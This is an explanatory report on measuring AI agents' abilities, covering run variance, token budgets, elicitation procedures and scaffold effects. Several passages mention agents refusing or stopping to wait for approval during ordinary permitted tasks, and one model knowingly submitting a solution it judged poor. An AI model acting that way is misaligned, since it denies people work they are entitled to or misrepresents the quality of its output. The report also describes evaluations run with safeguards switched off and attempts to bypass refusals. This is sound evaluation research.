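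A steady overall score can hide unstable results on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same agent five times on its coding benchmark, and the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.9 on a 100-point scale. Yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning and optimization problems, one agent solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs but only 14 in all three.

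A company with one particular job to do has no other tasks to average over. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared three runs of one pairing with three of another, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each.

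Three attempts were too few to determine which agent was better, but keeping the best one that followed the rules reliably produced a better program than a single attempt did.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance in its results to repeated runs, but that figure seems to include only shifts that affect a whole run at once. Random changes in the answers to individual items would be part of the unexplained variance, which was about a quarter of the total. The result therefore may not contradict the findings above.

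Adding runs or tasks cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from testing a model with only a few scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 22 agent benchmarks, including nine from Kapoor and Stroebl's leaderboard, where each benchmark used two or three scaffolds. It measured reliability from 0 to 1, as the share of score variation that reflects lasting differences. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models themselves.

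Some models suit a particular scaffold better than others do, and adding tasks doesn't change this advantage. If it varies as much as the models' lasting differences do, the reliability of a test with two scaffolds can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67. Four scaffolds raise the limit to 0.80. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. An evaluator who wants to rank models rather than finished products may therefore gain more from a third or fourth scaffold than from another thousand tasks.

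## Setting the token budget and the number of attempts

These calculations count every recorded failure as a real one, even if the evaluator stopped the run in the middle of a sound solution. How often that happens depends on how much computing the evaluator allows. Models score higher when they get more computing at test time, and this effect, called inference scaling, has become a major reason why published scores are too low.

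### Why evaluators stop runs

Evaluators cap the tokens, turns, minutes or dollars that a run may use, where a turn is one action by the model and the response it gets. A cap stops a confused agent from carrying on for days, and a shared cap makes results easier to compare. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that evaluators who set a cap also assume a larger budget would hardly change the score. That was mostly true until recently, because models lost track of their work and couldn't recover from mistakes. But tests by AISI and the security company Irregular showed that models from November 2025 onward could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget on computer-security tasks.

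If the token cap is too low, the score mostly reflects the cap rather than the agent's ability. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent that could write at most 115,000 tokens passed 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks, because it used up its budget before producing anything. With a cap of 230,000 tokens, it passed 32 of 62. The higher cap also cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of eight to fourteen, since runs with the lower cap used energy but produced almost no solutions.

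In a small control test, the instructions still gave the cap as 115,000 tokens while the software enforced 230,000, and the agent passed all four runs. The real cap therefore mattered more than the stated one. Telling a model its budget can still help, although METR (2026) says the size of this effect is unclear. Its review of ways to measure ability recommends telling both people and models their budget and how the evaluator will score them, since anyone would plan a day's work differently from a week's.

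### Tokens, turns and minutes

A time limit can favor different models than a token limit does. *DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark on designing algorithms, ranked eleven models by time used and by tokens used. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.47, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) favors counting tokens over clock time, because clock time includes delays from graders and other software. Several agents working in parallel can also use much more computing in an hour than one agent can. Turn caps are common for agents that operate a computer screen, and *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tests such agents at 15, 50 and 100 steps. But the amount of computation per step can vary, from a single click to an action that follows a long calculation.

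Even token caps may not be comparable across studies, because they may count different tokens. The cap in the power-electronics study counted only the tokens the agent wrote. In one successful run, the agent made 153 requests, and the input grew to 164,000 tokens per request. If it grew steadily, the model read about 12 million tokens in total. A report therefore has to specify which tokens its cap counts.

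McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, checked 61 published sources for seven benchmarks. Of these, 69% didn't state a token cap, 77% didn't state a time cap, and 56% didn't state the number of runs per task. When a report omits the caps, readers can't tell whether a model failed because it was weak or because it ran out of budget.

### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

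McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, then measured how much scores rise with larger budgets. Their main experiment covered five benchmarks and six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. They ran each task five times under each of two feedback conditions, for nearly 24,000 runs in total.

All runs used the same simple scaffold. When a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with the model's summary of it, so the run could continue. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if a judge found that three answers in a row meant the same thing.

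In the condition without feedback, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. With feedback, it received a message saying whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with partial credit, the feedback was the number of points earned. The researchers removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model with feedback could try every option.

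The study also reused AISI's earlier results on two cyber benchmarks. These again had five runs per task, but all with feedback. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run. Five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Across all seven benchmarks, the study covered 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

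The table shows the average gain across the six models on the main benchmarks, with both feedback conditions combined. The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, to put the benchmarks on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical published budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
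| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two largest gains, on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, are uncertain because the spread across models was nearly as large as the average gain. The FrontierMath gain also amounts to only between one and two extra problems out of 12, and newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

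TerminalBench's gain of 1.3 points looks small for a different reason, which is that its budget grew by only 37%. The score rose fairly steeply for such a small budget increase, whereas HealthBench barely improved when its budget grew 625-fold.

### Why another article reports much larger gains

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 article, reports that performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25% when the budget grew from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points reported by McFadyen and colleagues are compatible with this result because they cover a different part of the range. Their SWE-Bench Pro measurements start at 16 million tokens, above the article's 10 million maximum, and the two TerminalBench comparisons overlap only between 7.3 million and 10 million. Most of the rise therefore comes before the highest published caps.

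The figure an evaluator should use depends on her own cap. Published SWE-Bench Pro tests stop at 50 to 250 turns, which the researchers convert to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens. A test that stops at 50 turns could therefore miss most of the 25%, while one that stops at 250 would miss very little. TerminalBench's time caps range from ten minutes to 3.3 hours by task, with a median of 15 minutes. The 7.3 million figure corresponds to the longest cap, so published tests probably lose more than 1.3 points on most tasks.

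### Testing whether a score has leveled off

An evaluator can check whether a token cap is high enough by plotting a cumulative success curve, which shows the share of runs that have produced a correct answer by each token count. If she records the token count at each run's first correct answer, one set of runs with a high cap also gives the score for every lower cap. METR warns that this works only if the model doesn't plan around its budget. A model with a budget of 10 million tokens may use the first million to explore, but it would work differently with a budget of only one million.

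The slope at the cap shows how fast the curve is still rising:

slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log10(2)

Suppose a model scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 43% at the cap of 10 million. Doubling the tokens added 3 points, which is a slope of about 10 points per tenfold increase (3 / log₁₀ 2). Because the score was still rising at the cap, 43% is a lower bound on what the model can do. If the score kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 53% at 100 million tokens.

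McFadyen and colleagues treat a model as having leveled off when its slope is below 1, meaning its score rose by less than 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the largest budget, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks. On HealthBench, all six had leveled off within the usual budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while most of the newer ones kept improving.

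The threshold is very sensitive to chance. Two late successes are enough to exceed it with 500 runs, and one is enough with FrontierMath's 60 runs per condition. A small test can also miss a real rise. If none of 100 independent runs succeeds in the second half of the budget, the true share of late successes could still be as high as 3%, which corresponds to a slope of about 10. A flat curve from a small test is therefore weak evidence that the model has reached its limit.

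A curve can also flatten because a rule unrelated to tokens ends the runs. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of the runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model kept repeating an answer. A higher token cap would not have changed those runs, though a different scaffold might have. On TerminalBench, 34% of the runs without feedback ran out of tokens. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by recording why each run ended.

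A token budget that was high enough for last year's models may be too low for current ones. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance leveled off at some number of tokens for models from every release period, but that this number was higher for later models. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve keep getting harder as the budget grows.

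Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose 100 runs produce 2 successes with a budget of $2 per run, 20 with $5 and 25 with $10. If every run uses its full budget, a success costs $100 at the $2 budget, $25 at $5 and $40 at $10. The $5 budget is best for a claim about what a solution costs, but it misses a fifth of the successes that the $10 budget finds, so it is too low for a claim about the best the model can do.

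Large token budgets are expensive, and short runs can answer some questions. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues could tell successive generations of AI models apart by fitting a statistical model to only 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation used 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens. However, they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new AI model would solve, which is often what an evaluator most wants to know.

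### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens for a task can use them on one long run or on ten runs of 1 million each. A long run lets the model find and fix its mistakes, while separate runs let it start over, which helps if it tends to commit early to a wrong idea.

Short runs are useless if they end before any solution is possible. Jorgensen and colleagues found that successful runs tend to need similar numbers of tokens for a given task. If a task takes about 4 million tokens, ten runs of 1 million will probably all fail. The pass@k formula can't predict the result of a longer run here, because it assumes that every attempt has a real chance of success.

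McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that had the whole token budget with ten runs that each had a tenth of it, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. For HealthBench, they counted a score above the median as a success.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens needed before ten runs do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
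| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

Splitting the token budget across several attempts helped most on the two benchmarks made up of questions that the model answered without tools. On the other three, the model had to build up work over many steps, so splitting helped only when the total budget was very large. Newer models also gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run.

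Fresh attempts also seem to work better on programming-contest problems. Dong and Shigida (2026) tested models on 216 of them in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* and found that repeated independent attempts solved more than an agent did at the same cost. These problems are self-contained, so the result may not apply to work on a large codebase.

A sensible approach is to find out how long a single run keeps improving, then use the rest of the budget for more runs of that length. An evaluator who has to guess that length should use long runs for agentic tasks and many attempts for plain questions.

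### Time horizons at different budgets

The budget also affects a popular measure of progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Evaluators estimate it by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. If a model solves 80% of two-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks, its 80% horizon is two hours and its 50% horizon is eight hours.

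In its July 2026 article, AISI calculated 80% horizons on its narrow cyber tasks under different token caps. For the leading models of the time, the horizon was roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The larger budget also made progress look faster. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, using the 2.5-million-token cap. For models from the year before the July article, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. A trend that much steeper would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to about 2.9 months. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more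 consistently, while savings in tokens were less regular.

The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The two-hour figure probably doesn't describe the best models, because Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks even within 2.5 million tokens.

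AISI had good reason to keep the low cap for tracking progress, because without it success rates were too high to calculate horizons. A low cap can therefore keep a benchmark useful for comparing models, but the result shouldn't be taken as an estimate of the most a model can do.

The leading models have also improved since. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards switched off, these two models broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into that network.

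A study by Lyptus Research shows a similar effect of budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best models had a 50% horizon of about three hours with 2 million tokens. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with 10 million tokens raised its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. But this gave the model a second attempt at the tasks it had failed and kept its earlier successes. A model with an even chance on every task would go from solving 50% of tasks to 75% this way, even with the same token budget per run. A fair comparison would rerun the successes too.

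### How many tokens a long task needs

A fixed cap affects long tasks most. AISI looked at 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and recorded the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve each one. The results roughly fit a power law:

tokens needed = constant × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a human twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. If a one-hour task needs at least 1 million tokens, an eight-hour task needs about 4 million to 8 million. A cap of 2.5 million would make the eight-hour task impossible without affecting the one-hour task. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

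This relation gives an evaluator only a rough minimum for the token cap. It is based on the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so a typical successful run needs more. It also covers only tasks that some model solved, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Its estimates rise much faster with task length than the fitted equation's, so neither is a reliable guide to tasks far longer than those in the data.

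The equation also suggests that tokens aren't the only limit. Raising the cap 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, increased the horizon about sevenfold. If the cap had been the only obstacle, the horizon would have grown at least 20-fold according to the equation. Many of the failures on long tasks probably had other causes, such as a lack of skill or an unsuitable scaffold.

### How much of the gain a user would get

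Many users can't tell a model when its answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, extending the budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. As with pass@k, the higher figure applies only to users who can check each answer. For everyone else, the evaluator should report the result without feedback.

Even that result may be too high, because McFadyen and colleagues count the best answer in each run. Suppose a model answers 12, then 17, then 12 again, and the correct answer is 17. The run counts as a success, although a user would probably have taken 12. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct answer once they had found it.

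More answers also give a faulty grader more chances to accept a wrong one. For Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers compared their grader with two stronger models and found one false pass among 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, ten wrong answers have about a 0.5% chance of producing a false pass, which is far too small to explain the gain. But the 95% interval for the error rate goes up to 0.26%, and at that rate 100 wrong answers would have a 23% chance of producing at least one false pass.

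HealthBench's judge was much less reliable. Its scores differed from the stronger judges' consensus with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale where 1 is full marks. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but that holds only for an average, not for the best of several attempts. If an answer deserves 0.30, errors of this size would lift it above the 0.38 pass mark about 37% of the time. If the errors were independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass 99% of the time. The errors tended to cluster, so the real effect is smaller, but it could explain part of HealthBench's large gain from ten short runs.

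Extra compute doesn't help on every task. HealthBench's flat curve may mean that its questions depend on knowledge the model either has or lacks, or that the scaffold or the judge hid an improvement. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. *Stateless Language Agents* notes that the growing history in a long run can make agents behave worse or stop too early.

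But these studies used one simple scaffold per benchmark, and better scaffolds might achieve higher scores with the same number of tokens. Their results can therefore underestimate what an expert with better tools would achieve. They can also overestimate what a user without feedback would achieve.

### Correcting for lucky samples

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, studied a more ambitious way of picking the best result, in which a user sends each question to the model best at it. They collected ten answers per question from each of 21 models on 16 benchmarks.

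Taking the highest score any model gets on each question and averaging those scores gives too high an estimate of what choosing the best model for each question would achieve, because the highest score is often due to luck. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and each answers it once. At least one is correct 75% of the time, so the estimate is 75% on average, although no choice of model could do better than 50% on a new attempt. With ten answers from each of the two models, the estimate is about 59%. With ten answers from each of 21 such models, it is about 79%.

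Fowler and colleagues used two methods to correct for this. One calculates the inflated score from different numbers of answers per question and fits a curve to the scores, which fall as the number rises. The level that the curve approaches is the estimate for an unlimited number of answers. In simulations, the simplest such curve needed about 50 answers per question. The researchers had ten, so they used a more flexible curve.

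The other method fits a statistical model to all the answers at once. It estimates each question's difficulty and topic and each language model's aptitude for each topic, then uses these to estimate the chance of a correct answer. It picks the highest estimated chance instead of the highest observed score, so a lucky streak affects the result less. Both methods rely on assumptions about the data, and the researchers tested both on simulated data with known answers.

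The bias in accuracy was small, at 1.2% on average and up to 8.7% on one benchmark, probably because most models were either nearly always right or nearly always wrong on a given question. The bias in cost was much larger, at 37.5% on average, and made the best combination of models look cheaper than it was.

After the correction, choosing the best model for each question cut errors by an average of 54% compared with the best single model, and raised average accuracy from 82% to 89%. The paper also reports an 82% cut in errors, but this requires ten answers from every model and a judge that always picks a correct one, when there is one, at no cost. Part of that result may come from guessing. On GPQA-Diamond, a single answer from each model was enough to reach 100% accuracy. If the questions kept their usual four options, 21 blind guesses would include the correct one 99.8% of the time.

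On Terminal-Bench 2.0, collecting that many answers raised the score from 41% to 74%, but it also raised the cost per task from $2.61 to about $123.

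## Choosing prompts, tools and scaffolds

Extra attempts don't help a model that fails every time for the same avoidable reason. An agent that stops to ask for permission when nobody is there to give it will still score zero after a hundred attempts, although one more line in the prompt might fix the problem. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved models about as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

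That post summarizes a checklist the institute's researchers use. METR (2024) published guidelines for eliciting agents' abilities, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers elicitation in its July 2026 guide. These sources disagree on some points, but most of their advice fits into one procedure.

### From a baseline to a final score

Suppose an evaluator has 200 tasks in which an agent analyzes laboratory data and reports a number. She first divides them at random into 5 exploratory tasks, 145 tuning tasks and 50 final tasks, and sets the final ones aside. This split follows the International Network's starting point of two to five exploratory items, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score.

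She works through the exploratory tasks by hand to see how the model behaves and whether the software logs everything. Then she runs a baseline, with a plain prompt and a simple scaffold, on the tuning tasks. The model solves 58 of the 145, or 40%. She reads the 87 failed runs and notes why each one failed:

| Cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| The analysis was wrong | 51 |
| The answer was in the wrong format, such as "about 3.2 mg" instead of "3.2" | 20 |
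| The model asked the user a question and stopped | 10 |
| A tool crashed | 6 |

The last three causes are incidental because they have little to do with analyzing data. She fixes them one at a time and repeats the tuning tasks after each change. If she changed everything at once, a useful change could mask a harmful one.

A clearer format instruction brings the total to 70, since only 12 of the 20 badly formatted answers were otherwise correct. Telling the model that nobody will reply brings it to 75, and repairing the tool brings it to 78, or 54%. She then tries to reduce the wrong analyses by asking the model for a written plan. It solves seven new tasks but fails six that it had solved before. A net gain of one could easily be luck, so she drops the plan. She still records the attempt, since the AI Security Institute has its researchers report negative results so that colleagues don't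 repeat the work.

The evaluator decides when to stop using a rule she chose before she started. METR's rule is to fix every incidental failure, then continue until all the major causes of failure are dealt with, or until the five most important are dealt with if new ones keep appearing. Without such a rule, an evaluator may stop as soon as she likes the score.

Finally, she runs the 50 final tasks with both the baseline and the improved setup. The model solves 19 with the baseline and 26 with the improvements. She reports 52%, with a margin of error of about 14 points, along with the settings and the changes she tried.

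### Which failures to fix

METR sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them:

| METR's term | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and would work on almost any set of tasks. | A bug cuts off the instructions; the model refuses; it waits for approval; it wrongly believes it can't use the internet. |
| Real | No fix is obvious. | The model misunderstands a difficult concept or loses track of what it read earlier. |
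| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for these tasks but might do harm on others. | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; its browser can't display one particular website. |

In a borderline case, METR asks whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the mistake recurs in the same direction. Always underestimating the difficulty of tasks meets both criteria, but a model that overestimates the difficulty of some tasks and underestimates that of others probably lacks judgment, which is harder to supply with a prompt.

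The runs in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) show several kinds of problem. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. GPT-5 often ended its runs by offering to do more work if the user wanted, although there was no user. Claude Opus 4.5 once identified its solution as poor at the last step of a four-step plan but submitted it anyway. Fixing that mistake looks like a tradeoff, since an instruction to reconsider plans might help there but cause endless replanning on other tasks.

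The categories are a practical guide rather than an established classification. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". When it published them, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or tested whether the different kinds of failure behave as it expected.

Some faults show up in the pattern of scores. METR treats a low success rate on easy tasks as a sign of poor elicitation. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, METR suggests that the instructions may have two reasonable readings or the software may sometimes crash. Evaluators can also run the whole procedure on a familiar model, since a surprising result then probably comes from the procedure.

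### Refusals and badly served models

METR counts ethical refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of further training would probably remove them. Whether an evaluator should remove them depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. A buyer needs to know how often the product will decline a legitimate request. An official worried about a stolen model needs to know what the model could do without its safeguards. The International Network asks evaluators to report whether safeguards were on and to describe any attempt to bypass them and its effect.

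If refusals remain, the evaluator can still report how much they could have changed the score. The model in the earlier example answered 60% of the questions correctly and refused 20%, so it would have scored between 60% and 80% if it had answered everything. Its 75% score on the questions it attempted is a good estimate only if the refused questions were no harder than the rest.

Refusals can be hard to detect because a model may give a vague answer instead of refusing outright. The International Network suggests searching transcripts for typical refusal phrases and scanning them with a second model, then checking that model's labels against human ones. The Network knows of no robust way to prevent unintended refusals.

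A model can also score badly because of how its provider runs it. The provider may store the model's weights less precisely to save money, limit how much text it can read at once, or format conversations in a way the model wasn't trained on. An average score can't distinguish such a model from a weak one. The International Network recommends comparing results on the exploratory items with the developer's published scores.

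However, two to five items can reveal only a severe fault, since three correct answers out of five are compatible with a true score from 23% to 88%. The baseline on the tuning items is a much better comparison, and running a few hundred of the same items through a second provider is better still.

### Why the final items have to stay unseen

Suppose an evaluator tests ten equally good prompts on 100 items. Each prompt has a true score of 50%, measured with a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten measured scores will be about 7.7 points too high on average, so she will report nearly 58% instead of 50%. The average excess is 2.8 points for the best of two prompts and 12.5 for the best of a hundred.

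When all ten prompts run on the same items, they share some of their error, because an easy set of items raises every score. Only the unshared part can make the wrong prompt look best. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess drops to about 5.4 points, which is still larger than many score differences between leading models.

Running the winning prompt once on unseen items removes this bias. The bias returns if the evaluator then tries another prompt on those items and reports the better score. The International Network calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. METR compares scores on the tuning tasks and the unseen tasks, because a much higher score on the tuning tasks suggests that the setup fits them too closely.

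Items can leak between sets in less obvious ways. Questions about the same passage belong in the same set, or the evaluator will tune her prompt on a passage that reappears in the final test. Solved examples in a prompt can cause the same problem. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) mentions a report that the official few-shot agent for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, loads examples that overlap with the benchmark's test tasks.

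The split also reduces precision. If 25 of 100 items are kept for the final set, the margin of error is about 20 points at a score of 50%. The International Network notes that the number of tuning items matters more than their share, so large benchmarks can use a smaller share for tuning. An evaluator with 2,000 items could tune on 300 and report on 1,700, with a margin of error of 2.4 points.

### Where the guides differ

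METR and the International Network disagree most clearly about incidental failures that first appear in the final runs. METR tells evaluators to correct them by fixing the fault and rerunning the task, patching it and letting the run continue, or counting the run as a success. The Network accepts rerunning parts of a test after a bug, but it uses the final items only once the setup is finished and leaves other recurring failures to the next version of the test.

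The choice can change the result noticeably. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 final tasks, fails 12 for incidental reasons and 38 for real ones. The uncorrected score is 50%. Counting the 12 as successes gives 62%, which assumes that the model would have solved all of them. It solved 57% of the other 88, so it would probably solve about seven of the 12 in a rerun, for a score of 57%. Rerunning therefore gives the best estimate, and counting incidental failures as successes gives a cautious upper figure for judging danger.

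The documents differ here because they have different aims. METR wants to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all that work first, and its procedure includes some fine-tuning. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation both to find the upper limit of a model's abilities and to represent particular attackers, who differ in skill, expert knowledge and computing resources. The International Network asks for whatever level of elicitation suits the purpose of the test, which may be ordinary use.

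METR also says that decisions about which runs to exclude or repeat must not lower the total score. This rule makes sense when a developer benefits from a low score on a dangerous ability. A company selling its model benefits from a high score, so customers should insist that it check for lucky successes as carefully as for unlucky failures.

At the end of elicitation, METR wants the evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and it suggests having another team try. In its *Autonomy Evals Guide*, METR hopes that a small, experienced team can do this much elicitation within a month, but warns that correcting failures in the final runs may take a lot of labor. Testers who get a model a few days before its release have to do less elicitation, so their scores are more likely to be too low.

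### Three scaffolds on the same tasks

A prompt that works well in one scaffold may not be enough in another. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured how much the scaffold matters on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace registered the design and predictions publicly before collecting the data, and compared three scaffolds:

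- In ReAct, the model acts, reads the result and repeats.
- In planner-actor-rater, the model plays three roles. One writes a plan, one carries it out, and one decides whether the answer needs more work.
- In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without using tools, and a fresh prompt then carries it out.

Five models each had three attempts at 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the harder questions, excluding runs affected by a software defect. The last column shows the gap when those runs count as failures.

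| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap | Gap with defective runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69 | 75 | 86 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 6 | 6 |

The defect affected only the Claude models. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its software development kit didn't recognize, which ended the run. Opus lost 43 of its 258 planner-actor-rater attempts this way and none of its ReAct attempts. The 14-point gap is therefore accurate only if Opus would have failed all 43 anyway. If it had solved half of them, the gap would be 22 points.

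But the gap for Opus may have little to do with how the scaffolds organize the work, because ReAct also had different tools, with a full web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. Opus's scores differ by only 1.3 points between the two scaffolds with identical tools.

In the same comparison, Haiku did 26 points worse with planner-then-executor than with planner-actor-rater, while Gemini did 11 points better. This is good evidence that a scaffold's structure affects performance, and that the best structure for one model can be a poor choice for another.

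GPT-5.5's 6-point gap between the best and worst scaffolds is almost no evidence that one is better than another. With three scores and this many questions, chance would produce a gap of about 4 points on average even if the scaffolds were equally good.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, the gap between scaffolds shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but on the harder ones it didn't shrink. More elaborate scaffolds weren't always more expensive. Gemini with planner-then-executor was both the most accurate and the cheapest on the harder questions, at $0.23 per correct answer, compared with $1.20 for Sonnet with planner-actor-rater.

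The models also ran with reasoning mode off. Starace had planned to leave it on but turned it off because the costs were unpredictable. A model that reasons at length before acting may do some of the planner's work itself, so the gaps could be different in normal use. The questions and answers are also public, which may have raised some scores.

### How large the effect is elsewhere

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, report a similar gap for software repair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use that model reached 62.2%. Structure explains only part of the 29-point difference, because the best scaffolds typically also use more compute and contain prompts written for the benchmark, such as instructions to isolate the bug, write tests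 and try again. Such prompts would help less with other kinds of work.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold (or "harness") and 55.4% with Claude Code, the coding product Anthropic built for its own models.

Yet METR found no such advantage when it measured time horizons. It compared Claude Code with ReAct on the same model, and OpenAI's Codex with METR's own Triframe scaffold on GPT-5. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one that other copies of the model rate highest. Neither difference was statistically significant. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. A specialized scaffold can therefore raise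 a model's score by nearly ten points on one benchmark without measurably improving its result on another.

Small tests exaggerate these effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 27 points, or only 4 of 15 tasks. When the researchers repeated one combination with identical settings, its score rose from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks.

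### Whether models keep their rank

Differences in score would matter less if every scaffold ranked the models in the same order. Ndzomga tested a related question, whether a subset of tasks can predict how agents rank on the full benchmark. For agents whose scaffold was not used to select the tasks, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.92, and about 90% of pairs were in the right order. Starace cites Ndzomga for the finding that rankings stay stable when scaffolds change, which is slightly different from what Ndzomga tested.

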